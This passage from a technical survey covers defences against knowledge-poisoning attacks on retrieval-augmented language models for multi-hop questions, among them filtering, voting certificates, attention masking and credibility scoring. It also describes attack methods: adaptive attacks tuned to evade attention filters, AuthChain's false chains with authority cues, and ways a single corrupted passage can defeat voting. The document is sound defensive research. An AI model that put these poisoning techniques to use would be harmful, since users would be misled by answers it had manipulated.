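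The other three methods lost roughly a third or more of their F1 on clean HotpotQA questions. On Natural Questions, exact match without an attack fell from 17.5% to 15% with GRADA and to 10% with GMTP, but rose to 22.5% with ProGRank. The samples were small and the two benchmarks used different measures, so this is only tentative evidence that filtering reduces accuracy more on multi-hop questions.

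### Looking at the model's attention

Attention weights are numbers inside a language model that control how much it draws on each part of its input while producing each word. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025) add up the weights that each passage's most-attended tokens receive while the model produces its answer, and filter out passages with unusually high totals. They reason that a few corrupted passages can override many genuine ones only by having a disproportionate influence on the answer.

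The team explicitly assumes that corrupted passages are a minority, that the genuine passages agree on the correct answer, and that at least two of them support it. The last condition lets the filter remove one genuine passage by mistake without losing the answer. The running example does not meet this condition because only the Temple passage states her government posts. If the model rightly gives that passage a lot of attention, the filter might remove the only evidence for the last hop.

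Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, tested an attention-based detector called D-SCAN on multi-hop questions. It is a simple classifier trained on several measures of how attention is distributed, including its entropy across passages:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\log w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the share of attention that passage $i$ receives after adjusting for length. Entropy is highest when all passages receive equal shares and falls when a few dominate.

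Low attention entropy alone can't distinguish an attack from good multi-hop reading. If one corrupted passage receives 60% of the attention and four others receive 10% each, the entropy is 1.23 (using natural logarithms). If two gold passages receive 40% each and three distractors share the rest equally, the entropy is 1.27. Equal attention to all five passages would give 1.61. D-SCAN also uses attention to individual tokens, which may help separate such cases.

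With ten sampled answers per question, D-SCAN distinguished attacked from clean inputs with an AUC of 0.833 on HotpotQA, 0.934 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 0.906 on MuSiQue. With one answer, the AUC on HotpotQA was 0.801. The detector is therefore reasonably useful on multi-hop questions, but the test replaced two of the five retrieved passages with corrupted ones, so it doesn't show how well D-SCAN would detect a single corrupted passage.

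The clean inputs contained whatever the retriever returned, so they may often have lacked part of the reasoning chain. A model without decisive evidence may spread its attention widely, which would make clean inputs easier to tell from attacked ones. A harder test would compare one corrupted passage with a complete pair of gold passages that the model had used correctly.

Attackers can also optimise against attention filters. When Choudhary and colleagues designed attacks to hide the unusual attention pattern, up to 35% succeeded.

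## Isolating passages and counting votes

Voting, unlike filtering, does not require the system to recognise a corrupted passage. The system answers the question several times from different passages and keeps only what enough of the answers share, so one corrupted passage can change only one vote. Xiang and colleagues built a defence called RobustRAG on this idea and proved how well it works in the worst case. The proof depends on having several passages that can each answer the question, and a multi-hop question may have no such passage.

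### RobustRAG step by step

RobustRAG splits the *k* retrieved passages into groups of *w* consecutively ranked passages. By default, *k* is 10 and each group is a single passage. The model answers the question once for each group, without seeing the other groups, and can reply "I don't know".

A program then extracts keywords from each answer, mainly names, nouns, numbers and short phrases. Each keyword counts once per answer, however often the answer repeats it. If $n$ groups gave an answer, a keyword survives if its count is at least

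$$\mu=\min(\alpha n,\ \beta).$$

For short answers, $\alpha$ was set to 0.2 and $\beta$ to 3, so with ten groups the threshold is never above two votes. Finally, the model answers the question again using only the surviving keywords, listed alphabetically.

Another version of RobustRAG combines the model's predictions from each group as it generates the answer. For each new token, it adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each candidate across the groups and picks the candidate with the highest total. One group can add at most 1 to any total.

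### What the certificate proves

Let $\mathcal{A}(P,k')$ be every retrieved set that an attacker could create by injecting $k'$ passages into the original set $P$. The attacker can write anything in those passages and choose their ranks. Let $M(r,a)$ be 1 if response $r$ contains the correct answer $a$, and 0 otherwise. A defence $F$ is $\tau$-robust on question $q$ if

$$M\big(F(q,P'),a\big)\ge\tau\quad\text{for every }P'\in\mathcal{A}(P,k').$$

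For these questions, $\tau$ is either 0 or 1, and certified accuracy is its average over the benchmark.

An attacker can choose from infinitely many corrupted passages, but voting limits what they can do. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the corrupted passage pushes the tenth genuine passage out of the top ten. Of the nine remaining genuine passages, seven lead to the answer "Canberra", one about the early federal government leads to "Melbourne", and one leads to "I don't know". If the corrupted passage also produces an answer, nine groups have answered, not counting "I don't know", and the threshold is $0.2\times9=1.8$.

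| Keyword | Votes from genuine passages | Highest possible count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 7 | 8 | Always survives |
| Melbourne | 1 | 2 | Survives if the attacker adds a vote |
| Sydney | 0 | 1 | Never survives |

The final list can therefore only be "Canberra" or "Canberra, Melbourne". The certification procedure runs the model on both lists and certifies the question if both responses contain "Canberra". If more than 15 keywords depend on the attacker's vote, the procedure stops and counts the question as uncertified.

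This procedure needs the correct answer and a clean set of passages, so it can measure a defence on a benchmark, but users can't rely on it to check whether a particular live answer is safe.

The example also depends on many passages giving an answer. If only four genuine passages give one, adding the corrupted passage makes the threshold $0.2\times5=1$, and any word the attacker chooses will survive. The proof doesn't hold in that case and the published pseudocode doesn't check for it, so the certified figures are sound only if the team's code handled it separately.

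### Results on single-hop questions

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 questions from each benchmark, with passages from Google Search. RealtimeQA's questions are about recent news. The table shows accuracy without an attack and certified accuracy against one injected passage among the ten retrieved.

| Model and version | RealtimeQA, no attack | RealtimeQA, certified | Natural Questions, no attack | Natural Questions, certified |
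|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, keywords | 71% | 38% | 61% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B, probabilities | 62% | 37% | 62% | 29% |
| Llama-2-7B, keywords | 64% | 34% | 56% | 31% |
| Llama-2-7B, probabilities | 61% | 31% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5, keywords | 56% | 38% | 54% | 37% |

An undefended system has a certified accuracy of zero, because one passage could always change its answer. RobustRAG's best certified accuracy is 38% on RealtimeQA and 36% to 37% on Natural Questions. It reached 71% on a multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, where the system could count votes for each option. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from combining free-text answers.

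RobustRAG did much better against an actual attack than the certificate guarantees. When one corrupted passage repeated its false text ten times, Mistral's accuracy on RealtimeQA was 16% without a defence and 72% with keyword voting. The worst possible passage would leave accuracy with keyword voting between 38% and 72%.

The certificate is weaker if the attacker can alter a genuine passage instead of adding one, because the attacker can then choose the most useful passage, whereas an added passage can only push out the lowest-ranked genuine one. For keyword voting with Mistral, certified accuracy fell from 38% to 28% on RealtimeQA and from 26% to 20% on Natural Questions.

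### Why voting fails when the evidence is split

In the running example, neither true passage answers the question alone. With one passage per group, the model should reply "I don't know" to both. The corrupted passage connects Corliss Archer to a false post, so the model gives an answer when it reads that passage.

If the other passages also produce no answer, then $n=1$ and the threshold is 0.2. The false post is the only keyword left, and the model bases its final answer on it alone. An undefended model would have seen the two true passages together. Voting could therefore make the attack more successful, much as an entailment filter could.

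Larger groups might keep the chain together. If two gold passages are in random positions among *k* passages, and *k* is a multiple of *w*, the probability that they share a group is

$$\frac{w-1}{k-1},$$

because $w-1$ of the $k-1$ positions left for the second passage are in the same group as the first. For a question with $h$ gold passages, the probability is $\prod_{i=1}^{h-1}\frac{w-i}{k-i}$. With ten passages, this gives:

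| Group size | Number of groups | Two gold passages together | Three together | Four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 5 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 2 | 44% | 17% | 5% |
| 10 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures assume that the retriever found every gold passage, which can be optimistic. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) reports that on MultiHop-RAG, a benchmark whose questions need two to four facts, retrieving up to 25 results returned all the gold facts for fewer than half of the questions.

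Even when the chain stays together, usually only one group contains it. With two groups of five, the best outcome is one vote for the true answer and one for the false answer. With five groups of two, the default threshold can't exceed $0.2\times5=1$, so a keyword from a single corrupted group is always kept. An operator could raise the threshold, but that would also remove a true answer with only one vote.

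RobustRAG groups neighbouring passages, so the chance that a chain's gold passages share a group depends on their ranks. With groups of two, gold passages ranked first and second share a group. An attacker who inserts a passage at the top moves them to second and third, which puts them in different groups. With larger groups, the attacker can insert the passage into the group that contains both gold passages. This moves at most one of them out, so no uncorrupted group contains both.

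The certificate has to cover every rank the attacker could choose, so it can't protect an answer that depends on a single copy of the chain. Randomly assigning passages to groups would make the attack less reliable, but the tied vote would remain. In the version that adds up probabilities, for example, the certificate for short answers requires the leading token to be ahead by more than 1 when one group is corrupted, and a single group can't provide that lead.

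The Temple passage alone could still be enough if the model already knows the missing link. Mistral answered 30% of the Natural Questions sample correctly without any passages, but only 8% of the RealtimeQA sample. Some benchmark questions also have shortcuts that let a model answer them from one passage.

Keyword voting can even join facts from different groups. If the film passage leads to the answer "Shirley Temple" and her own passage leads to "Chief of Protocol", both may survive, and the model may connect them in its final answer. This may help explain why keyword voting didn't lower Mistral-7B's accuracy on HotpotQA in the tests reported in *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). But the same low threshold lets the attacker's keyword through.

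### Certifying one hop at a time

Xiang and colleagues tested only single-hop questions. They suggest splitting a multi-hop question into single-hop sub-questions and applying RobustRAG to each. They did not test this or work out a certificate for it, but a proof by induction is possible under certain conditions.

Suppose the program that writes the sub-questions, the decomposer, uses only the original question $q$ and the answers so far:

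$$q_t=g(q,a_1,\ldots,a_{t-1}).$$

The attacker can't change $q_1$, because it depends only on the user's question. If a certificate proves that the answer to $q_1$ is always $a_1$, then $q_2$ and its ranking of genuine passages are also fixed. A certificate for $q_2$ then proves that $a_2$ is fixed. Repeating the argument for each hop shows that the final answer is fixed.

In the running example, the system would first have to prove that its answer to "Who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*?" is always Shirley Temple. Its next question would then always be about her government posts, so the attacker couldn't redirect the search to Helen Gahagan Douglas. For a comparison question, the system could certify each person's nationality separately and then compare the two answers.

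The proof still holds if the same corrupted passage appears in the results of both searches, because each certificate already allows for one corrupted passage. It also covers an attacker who plants a different passage for each hop, as long as no search returns more than one of them.

Certifying that an intermediate answer is correct doesn't guarantee a correct final answer. "Shirley Temple" and "Shirley Temple or Janet Waldo" both contain the correct name, so RobustRAG's scoring rule accepts both, but they could lead to different second questions. A full certificate would require following every possible first answer through to the final answer. RobustRAG's procedure already lists the possible responses, so this is practical when the list is short.

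The bigger obstacle is that every hop needs enough true evidence. Xiang and colleagues note that useful passages must outnumber malicious ones, since otherwise even a person couldn't reliably answer from the passages alone. In the running example, only the Temple passage supports the second hop, so one corrupted passage is enough to tie that hop's vote. A new search for Temple's name might find more passages because she is famous, but an obscure official might have only one.

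Certified accuracy also shrinks with each hop. If 38% of sub-questions are certifiable and the hops are independent, the share of whole questions that are certifiable is $0.38^2$, or about 14%, for two hops and about 2% for four. If the hops are not independent, the two-hop share could be anywhere from zero, when no question is certifiable at both hops, to 38%, when the same questions are certifiable at both. Under independence, certifying half of all two-hop questions would require certifying about 71% of sub-questions at each hop, a level RobustRAG reached only on multiple-choice questions.

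The induction also fails if the decomposer takes retrieved text as input, because a corrupted passage could then change the second question even when the first answer is certified. Giving the decomposer only certified answers avoids this but leaves it with less information, and the off-the-shelf model that Kumar tested already produced weak sub-questions.

Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha (2026), in *Defense Against Knowledge Poisoning Attack on GraphRAG*, tested a related defence that lacks this kind of proof. Their system splits a multi-hop question into ordered sub-questions, looks for inconsistencies at each hop of a knowledge graph, removes suspicious entities and relationships, and adds back a small amount of missing evidence. On multi-hop benchmarks, it recovered much of the performance lost to the attack. This supports defending each hop separately, but a stronger attack could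 still reduce performance.

### Choosing documents that agree

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement to choose which documents to keep, rather than which keywords. The model first answers from each document alone. An entailment model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. Ties go to the set with higher-ranked documents. The model then reads the selected documents together.

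These results are for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents, one of them corrupted with false facts. A language model judged whether the answers were correct.

| Defence | RealtimeQA, no attack | RealtimeQA, corrupted document ranked 1st | RealtimeQA, ranked 10th | Natural Questions, no attack | Natural Questions, ranked 1st | Natural Questions, ranked 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 45% | 55% | 67% | 59% | 64% |
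| RobustRAG, keywords | 71% | 67% | 68% | 60% | 58% | 59% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% | 66% | 64% | 66% |

ReliabilityRAG kept nearly all of the undefended system's accuracy when there was no attack, probably because the model's final input is whole documents rather than a list of keywords.

Its guarantee covers which documents it selects, not whether the final answer is correct. If the entailment model makes no mistakes and fewer than half of the documents are corrupted, it selects exactly the genuine documents. The proof assumes that genuine documents never contradict each other and always contradict corrupted ones.

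Another theorem allows for mistakes by the entailment model, provided that at most a fifth of the documents are corrupted. The chance of selecting a corrupted document shrinks rapidly as the number of documents grows. But with nine genuine documents, the theorem requires the model to wrongly report a contradiction in fewer than about 5.6% of genuine pairs. The team's model was about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately hard one, so it may not meet this condition. In simulations with a 5% rate of such mistakes, using ten documents still gave good protection until about three were corrupted.

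The assumption about contradictions may fail completely on a multi-hop question. In the running example, neither the film passage nor the Temple passage gives a full answer that could contradict the corrupted one. Shen and colleagues drop documents that lead to "I don't know" before they look for contradictions, which could leave only the corrupted passage. If the system kept those documents, they still wouldn't contradict the corrupted passage, and the model would read them all together, as it would without a defence. The team didn't test the method on a multi-hop benchmark.

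Even the single-hop benchmarks had limited redundancy. On average, the correct answer appeared in 26% of retrieved documents on RealtimeQA, 31% on Natural Questions and 19% on TriviaQA. Two or three documents in ten are enough to outvote one corrupted document but not several.

Another version of ReliabilityRAG, for long lists of documents, looks better suited to two-hop questions. It draws 20 random pairs from 50 documents, answers from each pair, and selects pairs whose answers agree. Higher-ranked documents are more likely to be drawn, with each rank having 90% of the weight of the one above it.

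Suppose the corrupted document ranks first and the two gold documents rank second and third. On average, about 3.8 of the 20 pairs will contain the corrupted document, but only 0.3 will contain both gold documents. The chance that no pair contains both is about 74%. Most pairs are free of corrupted text, as the guarantee requires, but most of those clean pairs lack the information needed to answer the question.

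### Guarantees tested on HotpotQA

Two later methods have guarantees and were tested on HotpotQA, but neither guarantees a correct answer. PRA-RAG, by Tan and colleagues, forms every subset of three passages from eight retrieved ones, turns each subset into an embedding, and picks one near the centre of the majority. If one passage is corrupted, 35 of the 56 subsets are clean, which is a majority. If two are corrupted, only 20 are clean and the guarantee no longer applies.

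A subset of three passages can hold a two-passage chain, but any given pair appears in only 5 of the 35 clean subsets. Nothing in the method favors those five, because it selects a subset based on whether it is typical, not whether it contains enough to answer the question.

On HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, PRA-RAG cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 48% to 3%. Accuracy under attack rose from 17% to 37%, still well below the undefended system's 55% without an attack. The paper reports two figures for PRA-RAG's accuracy without an attack, 49% and 38%, so it isn't clear how much of the loss comes from the defence.

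The certificate limits how far the attacker can move the combined embedding. For this test, the average limit was 1.33 radians, or about 76 degrees. Two texts on quite different subjects could be that far apart, so the limit is little help in predicting whether the answer will change.

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how each passage changes the internal state of a separate language model. It removes the change that all the passages share, looks for a consensus among what remains, and keeps at most half of the passages (rounded up). Its theorem guarantees a set free of corrupted passages if corrupted passages are a minority, genuine passages have similar effects, and corrupted passages have clearly different ones.

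Genuine multi-hop passages may not have similar effects, since one might be about a film and another about a diplomat. The method could also discard one of the two gold passages and still satisfy its guarantee. If it kept five of nine genuine passages at random, both gold passages would survive only 28% of the time. Quan and colleagues nevertheless report low attack success and accuracy close to the undefended system's across their three benchmarks, including HotpotQA. The method may keep gold passages more often than random selection would, or many of the questions may not need both.

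## Changing how the model reads the passages

Filtering and voting can break a chain of evidence because they handle passages separately. Another group of defences keeps all the retrieved passages in the model's input and changes how the model uses them. In the running example, the film passage and the Temple passage both stay, so the model can still combine them. But the corrupted passage stays too, and the model has to avoid relying on it.

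### Sparse document attention

Dekel and colleagues developed sparse document attention (SDAG), which limits how information moves between passages inside the model. The model uses attention while reading as well as while answering, so its representation of each token draws on other tokens, normally only earlier ones. If the film passage comes before the Temple passage, information from the film passage can therefore enter the model's representation of the Temple passage before the model starts to answer.

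SDAG blocks this exchange with a mask, which sets which tokens may draw on which. Let $B_T$ be the instructions, $B_C$ the question and the answer so far, and $B_i$ the $i$-th passage. A token at position $r$ may draw on a token at position $c$ only if $c\le r$ and at least one of these conditions holds:

$$c\in B_T,\qquad r\in B_C,\qquad r,c\in B_i\ \text{for some } i.$$

Suppose the input contains, in order, the instructions, the film passage, the Temple passage, the corrupted passage and the question. When the model reads a word, it can always use the earlier words in the same part. The table shows what else it can use when reading each part.

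| Part of the input | Standard attention | SDAG |
|---|---|---|
| Film passage | Instructions | Instructions |
| Temple passage | Instructions, film passage | Instructions |
| Corrupted passage | Instructions, both true passages | Instructions |
| Question and answer | Everything before | Everything before |

Because of the last row, the final answer can still draw on all the passages. The model can't connect the film to Temple's career while it reads her passage, but it can once it reaches the question. SDAG changes only the mask, so it needs no retraining and removes no text.

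These are the results for Llama-8B with one corrupted passage among five:

| Benchmark | Attack success, standard | Attack success, SDAG | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, SDAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68% | 41% | 15% | 23% |
| TriviaQA | 47% | 20% | 54% | 69% |
| Natural Questions | 41% | 17% | 33% | 37% |

Attack success fell by 24 to 27 points on all three benchmarks, a relative drop of about 40% on HotpotQA and nearly 60% on the other two, so HotpotQA remained the most vulnerable.

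SDAG often prevented an attack without producing a correct answer. For every ten-point drop in attack success rate, accuracy rose by about three points on HotpotQA, six on TriviaQA and two on Natural Questions. The need to combine passages can't be the main reason for the poor recovery, since accuracy recovered least on Natural Questions, a single-hop dataset.

SDAG also helped larger models and reasoning models. On HotpotQA, it cut attack success from 59% to 40% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and from 84% to 44% for Qwen3 with reasoning. Accuracy rose by only three points in each case.

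With ten passages and Llama-8B, SDAG reduced attack success on HotpotQA from 66% to 28%. Adding the RAGDefender filter reduced it further to 14%, but lowered accuracy from 26% to 19%.

### Combining facts despite the mask

Preventing passages from interacting might also prevent a model from reasoning across them. Dekel and colleagues tested this by giving three models 1,000 HotpotQA questions with only their gold passages, none of them corrupted. They then fine-tuned each model with the mask in place on another 1,000 HotpotQA questions.

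| Model | Standard attention | SDAG | SDAG after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 78% | 71% | 92% |
| Qwen-7B | 78% | 75% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 79% | 73% | 80% |

The mask lowered accuracy by three to seven points, so it makes combining facts harder without preventing it. Brief fine-tuning recovered the loss, which probably occurred because the models had been trained with standard attention. But Llama's 92% doesn't show that the mask improves reasoning, because the standard version wasn't given equivalent fine-tuning.

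The test probably overstates how well the models combined facts, because they could have answered some questions from memory or from a single passage. The test also included no distractors and no attack on the fine-tuned models.

### Why the mask helps, and attacks designed against it

Dekel and colleagues argue that standard attention lets a corrupted passage distort the model's representation of the genuine ones. To test this on Natural Questions, they measured how likely the model was to begin the correct answer from the representation of one genuine passage at a time. The average probability was 4.9% with standard attention and 6.0% with SDAG.

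But this can't explain the main results, because the corrupted passage came last in those tests, where no genuine passage could draw on it even without the mask. In a separate test on Natural Questions, SDAG helped at least as much when the corrupted passage came last, cutting attack success from 45% to 27%, as when it came first, where attack success fell from 42% to 28%. The mask may also weaken the corrupted passage by preventing it from drawing on the others, but the experiments don't isolate that effect.

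Attack success with SDAG was 27% in that test but 17% in the main one, although the stated settings were the same. SDAG improved on standard attention in both tests, but the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

The team also tried two adaptive attacks, in which the attacker uses information about the system to revise the corrupted passage. In one, the attacker saw the genuine retrieved passages and wrote a false passage that overlapped with them. In the other, the attacker saw SDAG's answer and tried to contradict it. Each succeeded on about 18% of Natural Questions, barely more than the ordinary attack. An attacker who instead picked the passage most similar to the genuine ones from five prepared passages succeeded on 23%.

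None of these attacks was tailored to multi-hop questions. The mask would not stop the model from combining a false claim that Helen Gahagan Douglas played Corliss Archer with a true passage about her time in Congress, because the model would connect them when it reads the question, which is also where it is supposed to connect the two true passages.

SDAG also requires control over the model's attention mask, so an operator can apply it to an open-weight model but not to a proprietary model available only through an ordinary API.

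### Writing out the evidence

Other methods work through the text the model writes and don't need access to its internals. In *InstructRAG* (Wei, Chen and Meng, 2024), a model receives training questions with their retrieved passages and correct answers. For each question, it writes a rationale that identifies the useful passages and explains how they lead to the answer. The system then either uses some of these rationales as examples or fine-tunes the model on them. For a new question, the model writes a rationale without seeing the correct answer.

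This seems well suited to multi-hop questions. In the running example, a good rationale would give Temple's name from the film passage and then her posts from the other passage, making the connection explicit.

Wei and colleagues tested the method on 2WikiMultiHopQA with ordinary retrieval errors and no attacker. Llama-3-8B scored 45.6% with no passages, 43.4% with retrieved passages and standard prompting, and 50.4% with retrieved passages and example rationales. The passages therefore lowered the score under standard prompting but raised it when example rationales were added. The correct answer appeared in the top ten passages for only 40.7% of questions.

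Even without false evidence, fine-tuning the model to write rationales rather than plain answers raised accuracy on the multi-hop benchmark only from 56.1% to 57.2%. The same change raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 56.6% to 65.7%.

### Comparing passages with the model's memory

*Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's memory as another source. The model first writes a passage from memory, or none if it has nothing reliable to add. It receives this passage along with the retrieved ones, each labelled by source. It groups the passages that agree, separates those that conflict and discards irrelevant ones. It then proposes an answer for each group and chooses the one that seems most reliable.

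Neither the model's memory nor the retrieved passages are reliable enough to trust automatically. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 19.2% of questions correctly either with retrieval or without it, but not both. The answer from memory was the correct one in 47.4% of these conflicts. Astute RAG chose the correct answer in about 80% of them.

Wang and colleagues did not test Astute RAG on a multi-hop benchmark. On a bridge question, the model's memory helps only if it covers both the connecting fact and the final fact. The model might also discard the film passage as irrelevant because it mentions no government post. But Astute RAG, unlike a vote, shows the model all the passages together, so the model can still recover the chain.

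### Results against AuthChain

*One Shot Dominance* tested both defences against its own AuthChain attack, which uses one passage containing a complete false chain and signs of authority. Averaging its results over six models gives:

| Benchmark | Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | InstructRAG | 80% | 51% | 46% |
| HotpotQA | Astute RAG | 77% | 53% | 41% |
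| MS-MARCO | InstructRAG | 83% | 57% | 39% |
| MS-MARCO | Astute RAG | 88% | 63% | 29% |
| Natural Questions | InstructRAG | 76% | 54% | 41% |
| Natural Questions | Astute RAG | 81% | 63% | 29% |

Without a defense, AuthChain succeeded 87% of the time on HotpotQA and about 80% of the time on the single-hop benchmarks. InstructRAG roughly halved these rates. Astute RAG cut them by more than 60% on the single-hop benchmarks but by only 53% on HotpotQA. This difference could arise because the model's memory helps less with multi-hop questions, but it could also come from chance matches, which are more common on HotpotQA.

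With either defence, accuracy still fell by 18 to 29 points under attack. The experiment did not measure the accuracy of undefended systems under attack, so it doesn't show how many correct answers the defences recovered.

Astute RAG would have looked much more robust if it had been tested only against PoisonedRAG, an older attack. A PoisonedRAG passage succeeded on 16% of HotpotQA questions and 8% of questions on each single-hop benchmark. Chance matches could account for much of the 16%.

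*One Shot Dominance* attributes AuthChain's advantage over InstructRAG to how strong its evidence appears. A rationale shows how an answer follows from the passages but doesn't establish that the passages are true. A false rationale can look like the better argument because it can cite a single passage, while a correct one has to combine two.

InstructRAG's training probably does little to correct this. The model trains on questions for which it already has the correct answer, and must find the useful passages among ordinary retrieval results. This gives it practice at ignoring irrelevant text, but little at rejecting a relevant passage that gives a complete but false argument. Astute RAG can check such a passage against the model's own knowledge, but AuthChain's authority signals make the model more likely to rely on the passage instead.

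### Detecting false passages before answering

In *Why So Gullible?*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) developed Discern-and-Answer, which checks whether a passage is authentic before the model uses it. They altered some of the five passages retrieved for each question. One version trains a small classifier together with the question-answering model, and another prompts GPT-3.5 to identify the altered passages and ignore them.

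The table shows how well each version detected alterations written by GPT-4 on Natural Questions. Precision is the share of flagged passages that were actually altered, and recall is the share of altered passages that were flagged.

| Passages altered | Trained, precision | Trained, recall | Prompted, precision | Prompted, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 98% | 63% | 18% | 51% |
| 25% | 97% | 63% | 26% | 50% |
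| 35% | 96% | 69% | 38% | 51% |

The prompted model was barely better than random guessing, which would give a precision equal to the share of altered passages. Training made detection far more reliable, but the classifier still missed about a third of the altered passages.

Better detection only partly restored accuracy. Altering 25% of the passages lowered GPT-3.5's exact-match score from 50.4% to 23.8%. Putting the trained classifier's findings in the prompt raised it to 30.1%, recovering about a quarter of the loss.

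Dekel and colleagues used the prompted version in their one-passage test with Llama-8B. With five passages, it only reduced attack success on HotpotQA from 68% to 64% and raised accuracy from 15% to 16%. Attack success fell by seven points on TriviaQA and three points on Natural Questions.

The trained version could suit multi-hop questions better, because a classifier that judges authenticity should not reject the Temple passage for failing to answer the whole question. But Hong and colleagues trained and tested it only on single-hop questions, using altered versions of genuine passages rather than complete passages written by an attacker.

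### Training and credibility scores on multi-hop questions

*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several trained and untrained defences on multi-hop questions. The study sampled 1,000 questions from each benchmark and added one false document per question to the benchmark's own documents, which for HotpotQA normally include both gold passages. Llama-3-8B's exact match on HotpotQA fell from 49.9% to 19.3%, almost the same as the 18.9% it scored without any documents.

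Three of the defences use seven-billion-parameter models trained to handle unreliable text. CAG trains a model to take account of credibility labels. Self-RAG trains it to judge whether it needs retrieval and whether passages are relevant. Knowledgeable-R1 uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to teach a model when to fall back on memory. With one false document, they achieved these exact-match scores:

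| Trained model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAG | 5.8% | 3.8% | 1.2% |
| Self-RAG | 18.3% | 5.8% | 6.6% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 26.8% | 18.0% | 11.2% |

These low scores don't measure robustness alone. The main comparison gives no attack-free scores for the three models, so the models may simply be weak at multi-hop questions. CAG also tended to write long explanations, which exact match counts as wrong. On HotpotQA, it scored 21.5% by F1, which gives partial credit.

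Jiang and colleagues' own method, ReliableRAG, needs no training. It turns documents into short facts, such as "Shirley Temple – served as – Chief of Protocol", and a language model rates each fact's credibility. At each hop, the method scores every fact by

$$R=\alpha\,\Phi+(1-\alpha)\,\eta,$$

where $\Phi$ is the fact's relevance to the question and the chain so far, $\eta$ is its credibility, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. A model then adds one of the highest-scoring facts to the chain or decides that the chain is complete. Unlike a filter that looks for a complete answer, this method can keep two facts that are useful only together.

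CrAM is a related defence that reduces the model's attention to documents with low credibility scores. The table gives exact match for Llama-3-8B with one false document. The "ideal" rows appear to use credibility scores that identify the false document perfectly, while the others use ratings from a language model.

| Defence | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | 12.5% | 3.3% |
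| Drop low-rated documents | 38.6% | 23.4% | 15.3% |
| CrAM | 33.4% | 19.2% | 8.3% |
| ReliableRAG | 40.3% | 29.9% | 19.5% |
| CrAM, ideal | 50.8% | 20.0% | 19.8% |
| ReliableRAG, ideal | 53.4% | 45.4% | 29.1% |

With realistic ratings, ReliableRAG scored less than two points higher on HotpotQA than dropping low-rated documents did. Its lead was larger on the other two benchmarks, but some of that lead probably came from building better chains. In the ideal setting, it scored 45.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, while the ordinary system scored 23.5% even with no false document.

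ReliableRAG lost 13 points on HotpotQA when realistic ratings replaced ideal ones, and CrAM lost 17. Much of the remaining difficulty is therefore in identifying the false claim. ReliableRAG's evaluator rates each fact individually before the system builds a chain, so its ratings depend heavily on its prior knowledge. It may detect that Douglas did not play Corliss Archer, but it has less knowledge of obscure people and films.

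## Using multi-hop benchmarks to measure robustness

Most measurements of defences on multi-hop questions use HotpotQA, and a few use 2WikiMultiHopQA or MuSiQue. Researchers created these benchmarks between 2018 and 2021, years before PoisonedRAG, to test whether systems can combine facts. Some of the benchmarks' questions don't require combining facts, which limits what a robustness test can show. How a study counts and scores answers can also change its conclusion.

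### Building the benchmarks

For HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues paired Wikipedia articles when the opening paragraph of one linked to the other. They showed crowd workers both opening paragraphs and asked them to write a question that needed both. For comparison questions, they took two articles from the same list, such as a list of the highest mountains. The workers also marked the sentences that supported each answer.

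HotpotQA has two settings. In the distractor setting, a system receives ten passages, as in the running example, including distractors that share words with the question. In the full-wiki setting, it searches the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. The development and test sets leave out questions that models of the time answered correctly with high confidence.

Ho and colleagues used templates, Wikipedia text and structured data to create the questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA. *ConRAG* (2026) describes the dataset's four question types. Compositional questions chain two facts, comparison questions compare two things, and bridge-comparison questions do both. Inference questions express the chain as a single relation, such as "paternal grandfather" for the father of someone's father, so the wording gives no hint of the bridge entity. Each question comes with the facts that support its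 answer.

MuSiQue joins existing single-hop questions into multi-hop ones. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" To make sure that the second step depended on the first, Trivedi and colleagues removed the linking name from each second question, leaving something like "Who succeeded ___?", and tested whether trained models could still find the answer among ten paragraphs. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed the filter, meaning the models could not answer them without the name.

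The three benchmarks therefore suit different tests:

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hops | 2 | 2 or 4 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| Labelled question types | Bridge, comparison | Four types | Six arrangements of sub-questions |
| Marked evidence | Sentences | Facts | One paragraph per hop |
| Sub-questions and their answers | No | No, but facts supplied | Yes |
| Paragraphs per question | 10 | 10 | 20 |
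| F1 of a model that reads one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |

Researchers can use HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA to test whether an attack works better on bridge or comparison questions. MuSiQue is better for studying hop count, and its sub-questions let researchers attack one known step. The last row, from Trivedi and colleagues, shows how well a model can do on each benchmark without combining passages.

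### Questions that need only one passage

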